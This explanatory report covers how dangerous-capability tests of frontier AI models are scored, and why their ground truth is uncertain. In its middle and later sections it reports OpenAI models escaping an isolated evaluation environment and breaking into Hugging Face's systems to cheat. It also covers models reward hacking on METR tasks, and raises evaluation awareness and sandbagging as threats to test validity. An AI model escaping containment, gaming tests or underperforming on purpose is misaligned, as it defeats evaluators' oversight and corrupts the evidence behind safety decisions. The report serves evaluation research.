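# Ground truth and bias in tests of AI models' dangerous capabilities

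## What dangerous-capability tests measure and why the true answer is missing

A dangerous-capability test is a structured test of whether an AI model could contribute materially to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, and use the results to decide when to release a model and which safeguards to put around it.

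Measuring how often a test gives the right verdict requires comparing its results with the truth, but for most dangerous capabilities the truth is unknown. Testers instead use a reference label, which is the verdict they treat as true when they score or check a test. The label may come from an expert's answer key, a grader, a model built to have a known capability, or a trial with people.

### Capabilities and thresholds

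Most of the testing covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The worry is that a model could give people with modest training the practical knowledge of biology and chemistry that specialists acquire over years, or could find and exploit software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Developers also test for automated AI research, which injures nobody directly, because a model that speeds up AI research could bring on the other dangers before oversight has caught up.

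Several developers have tied these tests to written thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each field. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

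| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering work for a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
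| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its rules, but the company still applied the Critical cyber threshold in this form in September. The law has also begun to affect these documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

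The thresholds describe what could happen in the world, using words like "meaningful" and "many", so somebody has to decide whether a test score meets the description. The wording itself can also be unsettled. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had set its threshold for AI research at compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling the productivity of researchers, and a model might well do one without the other. Anthropic (2026) settled on the pace of progress in an April revision. In February the company had already conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this kind of threshold, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's tests of its newest model, the blogger thezvi agreed that Claude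 Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have crossed it.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how test results can lead to safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it held back parts of the model's development as a precaution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported that the model scored 100% on a public benchmark (a standardised set of test tasks) built from known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones, and Astra did far better on these than its predecessor. Experts then used Astra to test a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws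 and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI designated the model Critical and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The test results are strong evidence by the standards of the field, but OpenAI had to judge whether results from one browser and one operating system extended to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and it had no independent answer to check that judgement against.

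### The reference standard in medicine

Medical researchers have long judged tests by comparing them with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing who has a condition. To find out whether a quick swab detects an infection, for example, they swab a group of patients and also check them with a reference standard such as a laboratory culture or months of follow-up. The reference standard can be wrong, but it is more accurate than the swab and does not depend on the swab's result.

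Every patient then falls into one of four cells. Here is the same table for an imaginary group of 100 AI models, on the assumption that somebody knows which of them have a given capability:

| | Capability present | Capability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
| Test negative | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

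Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects: 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly clears: 72 out of 80, or 90%. The base rate is how common the capability is in the group: 20 out of 100, or 20%. (How far to trust a single positive or negative result, its predictive value, depends on all three.)

Without the reference standard, the testers see only 24 positive results and 76 negative ones. A perfect test would produce these totals in a group with 24 capable models. A test with a sensitivity of only 50% could also produce them in a group with 40 capable models, by catching 20 of them and raising four false alarms. More results of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, because sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the table's columns and the testers know only the row totals.

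The lack of a true answer most affects estimates of sensitivity, the share of models with the capability that a test correctly identifies, because testers can estimate it only from models that certainly have the capability. Sensitivity is also the figure that matters most for safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that missing a model that helps a malicious user cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm, and that testers should plan their studies accordingly.

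### One virology question, three reference labels

So far, "the truth" has meant whether the capability is present. In practice, a dangerous-capability test raises three separate questions, and each needs its own reference label. For example, one item on a virology test describes a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The item is meant to measure troubleshooting skill, which people mostly learn by working in a lab.

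At the level of the answer, a test measures whether the model's reply is correct. In virology tests, virologists write an answer key, and a grader compares the reply with it. Experts can disagree or make mistakes, but they can also debate the answer, and someone could repeat the experiment if it is harmless. Cyber tests often have a more reliable label at this level, because an exploit either works on the test machine or fails.

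One correct answer doesn't show that a model has the ability being tested, since the model could have guessed it or memorized it from the training data. Testers therefore use many questions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a score of, say, 60% supports a prediction about further questions from the same set, but applying it to real tasks requires assuming that the set is a good proxy for them. A reference label for the ability itself would have to state what the model can do on real virology problems with good tools and a determined user, and no answer key contains that information.

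At the level of harm, the question is whether a model makes a harmful outcome more likely than it would be with only textbooks and a search engine. Uplift is the improvement in what people achieve with a model compared with what they achieve without it. A correct diagnosis of a laboratory problem gives a novice no uplift if they could have found it online, cannot carry out the repair, or lack the materials. It may matter a good deal to a trained person who was stuck on that step. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the image of a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs, so what the model adds depends on which rungs are missing.

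Results at these levels can differ. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task than non-experts with only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, in which access to AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage task. The studies used different tasks, and a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. Still, someone who saw only the protocol results would have expected a larger effect in the laboratory.

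Most of the cheap tests have their reference labels at the level of the answer, whereas OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a claim about novices and threats, close to the level of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's three types of assessment are so many ways of crossing that distance:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. The older verdict serves as the reference label, so any error in it carries over to the new model.
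- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, that experts believe stands between an attacker and success. If the experts have picked the wrong bottleneck, a correct result about the skill leads to a wrong conclusion about the danger.
- In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe version of a long stretch of the attack, with and without the model. It comes nearest to the level of harm and takes the most time and money.

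### Why the medical remedy is mostly unavailable

Medicine can check a test by using a better method to establish the truth for a sample of patients. Ethics and law prevent researchers from doing the same for AI models, since nobody may release a pathogen or attack a hospital network to learn whether a model's help would have sufficed. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that researchers must use safe proxy tasks. They propose validating a proxy by showing that its results predict results on other, similar tasks, explaining at least a quarter of the variation in fresh data. This check is useful, but the threshold is modest, and researchers must still extrapolate from safe tasks to the dangerous one. Waiting to see what happens, as doctors sometimes can, doesn't help either, because the awaited event is the one everybody wants to prevent, and a year without it may only mean that nobody tried.

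Cyber is a partial exception, because testers can attack their own machines. In July 2026, during an internal cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models also escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident showed, for one target, that the models could cause real harm, but no test plan could have permitted the break-in.

A second obstacle is that, unlike whether a patient has an infection, what a model can do depends partly on the tester. It depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Much of that effort goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, retries and a budget during a task. In an old example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since superseded, exploited 5% of one class of software flaws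 in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model a new harness, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A success therefore shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may show only that the testers did too little elicitation. This can happen in developers' own tests too. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

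A model's behaviour can also distort the result. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Reward hacking is getting a high score through a shortcut that does not show the ability the test is meant to measure.

None of these concerns is purely hypothetical. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the output of Anthropic's newest models than in that of any other recent Claude model, and that the company said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company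 believes. OpenAI plans to address sandbagging either by finding elicitation methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The Hugging Face break-in was a case of reward hacking, since the models took information that helped them cheat on their evaluation. A score earned with stolen solutions doesn't measure the skill under test, though the theft was fair evidence of cyber ability.

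Lastly, there is too little time to establish the true answer before models change. Researchers can spend years measuring the accuracy of a medical test because the disease will mostly stay the same, but AI capabilities can change within months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026 and designated one Critical in September. Large studies with human participants take months to plan, run and analyse, so their results tend to describe models that developers have already replaced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a formula estimated on older models to forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a set limit. This would save a lot of time when the new model is similar to older ones, but the forecasts are least dependable when it far outscores them all, which is when a developer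 most needs the answer.

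## Answer keys, graders and errors in scoring

A score on a question-and-answer test can be wrong because the answer key contains errors or because the grader misjudged the replies. Readers cannot tell from the published percentage how often either happened.

### Writing a key when few people know the answer

Developers of dangerous-capability tests can rarely check an answer in a textbook, because the skills that would help an attacker most are often ones that people cannot simply look up. They therefore recruit specialists to write questions from their own work and supply the answers. But a specialist can mistake one laboratory's habit for a general rule, or word a question so loosely that a second answer is just as good.

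Review by other specialists catches some of these errors, and it catches more when the reviewers' judgments are independent. Suppose three reviewers each judge a yes-or-no point correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three learned the same wrong rules from the same textbook, they will make the same mistakes, and the extra reviewers add nothing. Agreement between experts is therefore good evidence that an answer isn't just one person's idiosyncrasy, but weaker evidence that it is true. It is weaker still when reviewers see the author's answer before working out their own, because they can easily accept a plausible answer without checking it properly.

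Recorded results can replace expert opinion as the answer key. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that assesses models before their release, scores several tasks in ABLE, its test of protein design, against existing records such as a database entry or measurements from published experiments. In ReproBAIT, another of its tests, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it, and is scored against the original tool's published performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of that performance on average, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

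Keys of this kind cover only what researchers tried, so a scorer may give no credit for a new design that would have worked. A model may also have seen a published result in training. Unpublished results avoid this second problem, and SecureBio's experts had one available when they examined a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship. They gave the model a research aim and a set of samples, and the experiments it proposed largely matched those of a then-unpublished follow-up study. Memorization cannot easily explain the match, but this is a single case, and the experts themselves judged how close it was.

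### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025. Experts wrote the questions, which were also reviewed, and the test has a human baseline. It covers practical laboratory methods with dual-use potential, meaning that the same technique could be used for vaccine research or for a weapon. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, as well as a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous.

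SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a conference, who had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six years. These 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own lab experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question double-blind. Non-experts next tried to answer the questions with the help of web searches, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

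Each question describes an experimental scenario and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Testers can leave it open-ended or provide a list of options. SecureBio also uses a multiple-response format, in which a model must select every correct option. This is much harder to score well on than an ordinary multiple-choice exam. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will get all five right only about a third of the time, while guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. A model with a good deal of partial knowledge can therefore still get a low score.

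For the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their declared specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, and scores have risen a lot since. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares the VCT with two other widely used public biology benchmarks. Models had largely saturated the other two, scoring too near the top for the results to distinguish between them, but they still had room to improve on the VCT.

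Scores on the test can still rise, although the best models already outscore every human expert in SecureBio's sample. The highest score is self-reported, from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

| Who answered | Who ran the test | Score | Standing among human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | SecureBio | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | SecureBio | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
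| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SecureBio | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| OpenAI o3 | SecureBio | 43.8% | 94th percentile |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | SecureBio | 52.0% | Above every expert tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (without OpenAI's Codex harness) | SecureBio | About 54% | Above every expert tested |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 67.4% | Not reported |

The score in the last row may not be comparable with the others. xAI does not state in the model card which questions it used or in which format, and both can vary. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full test at 279 questions, 172 of which need images. This leaves 107 text-only questions, but SecureBio counts 101. The 13-point gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol could come from a better model, an easier version of the test, or both.

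xAI and SecureBio also draw different conclusions from high scores. xAI places Grok 4.6 below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge and infers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". SecureBio argues that developers should treat expert-level troubleshooting as dual-use in itself, because the same skill can fix both harmless and harmful experiments. The VCT cannot settle this disagreement because it tests whether a model's answers are correct, and the disagreement is about harm.

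Virologists missed almost four in five questions in their own specialities, an expert baseline odd enough to need explaining. Part of the reason may be harsh scoring, and part may be that each virologist knows the practical tricks of only a few laboratories. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. SecureBio's explanation is that each key records the consensus of a few virologists, and that models are better at finding this consensus than any one virologist because they are trained on so much of the field's writing.

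The models' results support part of this explanation. If the keys were mostly arbitrary, a model that had never seen them could not match them more than half the time. The keys must therefore reflect something that models can learn from the literature. However, the keys could reflect the literature even where it is wrong, and only an experiment could show whether the consensus answer works in the lab.

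### Faulty keys and broken tasks

In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, even though mathematics should be one of the easier fields in which to write a correct answer key, since anyone with enough skill can check a proof. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, are broken. It had already found many faulty checks in the older SWE-bench Verified.

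FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro show that many faults can remain in prominent benchmarks, even in fields where checking is comparatively easy. These benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, and their error rates can't be applied directly to virology. But virologists can't check an answer by calculation, so there is little reason to assume that their answer keys have fewer errors.

Faults in a test can raise or lower scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists common ones, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions, missing files and scoring rules that require details not mentioned in the question. Most of these cause good replies to be marked as failures. But if the test environment contains a hidden answer file, a model can get credit for a task it could not do.

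Errors in an answer key also matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of a test's 100 questions. A virologist who answered every question correctly would score about 90%. A model that scores 54% misses 46 questions, and at most 10 of those misses can be due to errors in the key. A model that scores 85% misses 15, and errors in the key could account for most of them. A developer comparing two strong models may then be measuring which one better reproduces the key's errors.

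SecureBio has already met a mild form of this problem when testing models on the VCT. In a few cases, the models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and SecureBio began to consider how to measure progress "on topics in which expert knowledge stops being a reliable yardstick". When a model that outscores every expert disagrees with the key, it could be wrong or it could be right about something the experts missed, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

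If experts review only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key, they bias its score upward. For example, if a model agrees with the key on 54 of 100 questions and the reviewers decide it was right on 6 of the other 46, its score rises to 60%. Nobody has checked the 54 agreements, some of which may be mistakes that the model and the question writers share, so this kind of review can raise the score but never lower it. A fairer audit would include a random sample of the agreements and hide from the reviewers which answer came from the model. For harmless questions, repeating the experiment would be better still, but few test developers could afford to do that for hundreds of questions.

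Writing harder questions only postpones the problem, because fewer people can check the answer key or provide a baseline when the knowledge is rarer. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, more than any human expert. When SecureBio ran the pre-release GPT-5.5 on this test, the only expert who outscored it had answered just two questions.

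### Automatic checks, expert rubrics and model judges

Even with a perfect answer key, someone or something has to compare the reply with it. Automatic checks are the cheapest and most consistent method. In CyberGym, a benchmark on which xAI reports 79.7% for Grok 4.6, agents have to reproduce crashes caused by known software flaws, and a program can detect whether the software crashed. But such a program can only check what its author thought to specify, so it may reject a working solution in an unexpected form or accept a reply that meets the specification without doing the task.

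Open-ended answers need more flexible scoring. Real laboratory work is often ambiguous, and in *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues criticise most biological benchmarks for avoiding this ambiguity by keeping to narrow factual questions. Their benchmark has 750 expert-written research tasks, though it is not a test of dangerous capabilities. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain and sometimes what it must not. World-Class Bio has both kinds of rubric, so a reply can lose credit for a serious error even when it also includes the right idea. Expert graders can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but they are slow and expensive, and two of them may read the same criterion differently.

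Refusals make grading harder. The pre-release GPT-5.5 often began its answers to ABLE tasks by declining to help, then offered a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the criteria for the original task. On one task it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned some credit. Scoring every refusal as zero would miss this help. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores instead leave out every run with a refusal, so they cover only the tasks the model was willing to do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, got a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5 on a test about human pathogens after refusing more than 90% of the test.

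Testers increasingly use another language model to grade replies against the key or rubric. Such a judge can grade thousands of replies at low cost, and SecureBio uses one for the planning task in ABLE. Grading is relatively easy when the judge has a short, definite answer to match. It is much harder when the judge must decide for itself whether a long plan would work, because the judge may lack the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, note that model judges tend to give overly similar verdicts and to avoid extreme categories. These errors do not cancel out over many replies.

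### Correcting for a judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the total without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Rogan and Gladen published this method in epidemiology in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

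Suppose that the judge labels each reply as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect replies that it rejects. The replies that it passes are a mixture of correct ones that it recognised and incorrect ones that it let through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

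observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which just means that the judge does better than chance.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 passes 8% of a model's replies to a hard set of questions. The true rate of correct replies is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.85, which is about 3.5%. This is less than half the observed rate. Out of 1,000 replies, about 35 are correct, and the judge passes 32 of them. It also passes 5% of the 965 incorrect replies, or 48, which brings the total to the observed 80.

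A judge that is right at least 90% of the time on both kinds of reply can therefore make the success rate look more than twice as high as it is, because incorrect replies are so numerous. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high whenever the true rate is below one third and too low whenever it is above. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model's first successes at a hard task will usually be rare, so the raw figure will tend to exaggerate how often it succeeds.

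Now suppose that the same judge passes only 4% of the replies. The formula gives (0.04 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or about −1.2%, which is impossible. The inputs are inconsistent, because a judge with a specificity of exactly 0.95 would pass 5% of the replies even if all of them were incorrect, and would pass fewer only by chance.

With a small sample, chance is a good explanation for the measured rate of 4%. Out of 200 incorrect replies, the judge would pass 10 on average, so passing 8 would be unremarkable. Out of 10,000, it would pass about 500, and a count of 400 would be very hard to explain by chance. In that case, the judge's specificity on these replies is probably higher than 0.95. If it were 0.97, the same 4% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.1%.

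Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, which prevents anyone from reporting a negative success rate. But an estimate of −1.2% doesn't show that the model never succeeds, even if a tester replaces it with zero. It means the judge's errors are large enough to hide any successes. Uncertainty about those errors matters even when the estimate looks plausible. If the specificity of 0.95 came from only 100 human-labelled incorrect replies, the 95% interval around the earlier estimate of 3.5% would run from zero to about 8%, however many replies the judge had graded.

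An alternative called prediction-powered inference does without sensitivity and specificity. The testers let the judge grade all the replies and have people grade a random sample of them. On this sample they measure how far the judge's average is from the human average, and then subtract the difference from the judge's overall figure:

estimate = judge's rate on all other replies − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

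If the judge passes 8% of 10,000 replies, and in a further sample of 400 it passes 32 (8%) while human graders pass 14 (3.5%), its pass rate is 4.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 3.5%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, this estimate is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen one when the human-graded replies are a random draw from the same population. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased when the graded replies are not such a draw, for example when they come from an older and weaker model. They show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased under such a shift if the judge's error rates stay the same. But a new model's wrong answers may be much more convincing than its predecessor's, and a judge that rejected 95% of the old ones may reject far fewer of the new ones. For a frontier model, it is safest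 to have people grade a fresh random sample of its own replies, which also makes the more precise estimate valid.

The Rogan-Gladen formula and prediction-powered inference differ most when a judge flags nothing. Suppose a judge finds no hazardous content in 10,000 replies or in the human-graded sample, but the human graders did find some in the sample. The judge's estimated sensitivity is then 0 and its specificity is 1, so the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. In prediction-powered inference, the judge's flag rate is zero in both sets, so the estimate is the share of the sample that the human graders marked as hazardous. This estimate is valid, but all of its information comes from the few hundred replies that people read. A report of "no hazardous content in 10,000 replies" would overstate how much evidence there was.

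Both methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the human graders either agree or have settled their disagreements by some fixed procedure. If the answer key to a virology test is wrong, even a perfectly corrected judge will reproduce the virologists' error.

### Reward hacking and the time horizon

These corrections also assume that a grader's errors happen at a steady rate. Reward hacking undermines this assumption, because a model that looks for shortcuts is looking for the cases the grader gets wrong. For example, a program might check a piece of software by comparing its outputs with a stored list. The program rejects software whose mistakes produce wrong outputs, but if a model finds the list and copies from it, every output matches and the program records a success. A check that never passed a wrong solution from last year's models may pass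 many from this year's, so the specificity measured on the older models can't be assumed to hold for the newer ones.

The clearest figures come from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks. METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time that a human typically needs to complete it. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a time horizon of six hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take people about six hours. The model itself may take a different amount of time, and it may fail some shorter tasks.

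METR's raw test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those, according to OpenAI. The fall is large because success rates can decline slowly as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds on 55% of ten-hour tasks, 50% of twenty-hour tasks and 45% of forty-hour tasks, its time horizon is twenty hours, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Taking five percentage points off each success rate would cut the horizon to ten hours, and adding five would raise it to forty.

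With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of counting rule mattered far more. METR's June 2026 estimate of its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheated runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The estimates differ because each rule gives a different success rate. If a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheated runs, its success rate is 40%, 57% or 70% under the three rules, respectively.

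The argument for counting a shortcut as a failure is that the model did not do the work. A copied answer doesn't show whether a model can carry out a long research project, and evaluators should give credit only for what the model has shown. But a model that took a shortcut might also have succeeded without it, so the resulting score is best read as a lower bound on the model's ability and is a poor basis for declaring it safe.

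Excluding the runs in which the model cheated avoids guessing what would have happened in them otherwise. This would be sound if the model cheated at random, but models seem more likely to cheat when a task is going badly. In that case, the remaining runs are disproportionately ones that were easy for the model, so the estimate is too high.

A reasonable argument for counting cheating as success is that an attacker cares about the outcome, not whether the model followed the rules. Finding a hole in a scoring system also takes some of the same skills as breaking into a computer, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The objection is that many shortcuts exist only because the task is a test. Outside a test, there is no stored list of answers to find, so a model that reached a 270-hour horizon by finding such lists could not do 270 hours' worth of useful research.

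The right way to score runs in which the model cheated depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. If the claim is about honest research ability, counting those runs as failures is the most defensible rule, with the figures from other rules reported alongside to show how much the result depends on the choice. If the claim is about what a model could do to a computer system, each cheated run is worth examining, because some will be trivial and others will demonstrate the skill being tested. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much this changed the estimate. Closing the shortcut and rerunning the tasks would be better than any counting rule, provided the model did not find another shortcut.

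Human reviewers can miss cheating, so even the lowest figure may include some. METR did not consider its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. In May, it had already warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and both of the higher figures far exceed that limit.

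## When a failed test shows that a capability is absent

Cheating can make a score too high, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to interpret low scores. When a model fails a test of a dangerous capability, the developer would like to conclude that the model doesn't have it. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model failed the test.
2. If the model had the capability, it would have passed.
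3. Therefore, the model does not have the capability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Testers can check the first, that the model failed the test, by grading carefully. The second, that a capable model would have passed, describes something nobody has observed. It amounts to a claim that the test's sensitivity, which testers can seldom measure, is close to 100%.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that developers' safety plans rely on the second premise without stating it. They divide it into three assumptions: the testers have considered every way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous one, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate.

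Whether a test task can stand in for a dangerous one depends partly on its difficulty. If a model fails an easy task that every attacker would have to complete, it probably can't carry out the attack. But a model that fails a task harder than the attack may still be capable of the attack.

OpenAI used this kind of argument to place GPT-6 Astra below its Critical threshold for biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect the protein's function, and its best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI reasoned that this problem is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score "may indicate limited Critical capabilities". That is sensible, but the 0.60 threshold came from internal discussion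 and a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI had no model known to be at the Critical level on which to try the test.

### What a success settles

A verified success does not depend on the second premise. If a model did something, it was able to do it, even if a better prompt or a larger budget would have made it easier, and no later failure can show otherwise. When OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a hardened browser, for example, it took 29 hours to produce a working attack. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

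The experts' check was necessary because a success proves only that the model can do what it did. On one task in a public benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but broke in through a different known flaw that it recalled from its training data. This success is poor evidence that Astra can exploit flaws it has never seen.

### A model that fails in October and succeeds in November

Suppose that a model fails to break into a test network in October. In November, the testers run the same model, with no further training, in a harness that keeps better notes of what it has already found, and it succeeds. Whether the October report was wrong depends on what it claimed:

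| Claim about the model | Evidence needed | True in October? | True in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke into the network in the test | A record of the run | No | Yes |
| It can break in under the best elicitation tried so far | Records of every attempt to date | No | Yes |
| A determined user could get it to break in | A success, or a good argument that nobody could achieve one | Yes, though nobody knew | Yes |

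If the testers had reported that the model lacked the capability, they would have been wrong even at the time, because the model itself did not change. A report that it had failed with a particular harness would still be accurate in November. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers have drawn out of a model and the best performance anyone could draw out of it. Testers discover part of the gap whenever a new method works, but they can't tell how much remains.

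The November success could fairly be attributed to the harness rather than the model if the harness contains expert knowledge, such as a step-by-step plan of attack. But a harness that only stores notes and retries failed commands adds no knowledge of hacking, and any competent programmer could build one. A decision about safety should depend mainly on whether the people who might misuse the model could supply whatever it was missing.

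OpenAI recommends that testers making a claim about capability use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. Testers still have to guess who that user is, and they can't try methods that nobody has invented yet. These limits are less serious when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can add safeguards after a discovery like the one in November. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back, so a finding that a capability is absent has to hold for as long as anybody keeps a copy.

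### Weak harnesses and small budgets

To defend the second premise, testers have to rule out other explanations for the failure. The simplest is a poor prompt, which may not make clear what counts as success or which tools the model may use. Testers can deal with this with fairly little effort by trying several prompts and reading what the model did with each.

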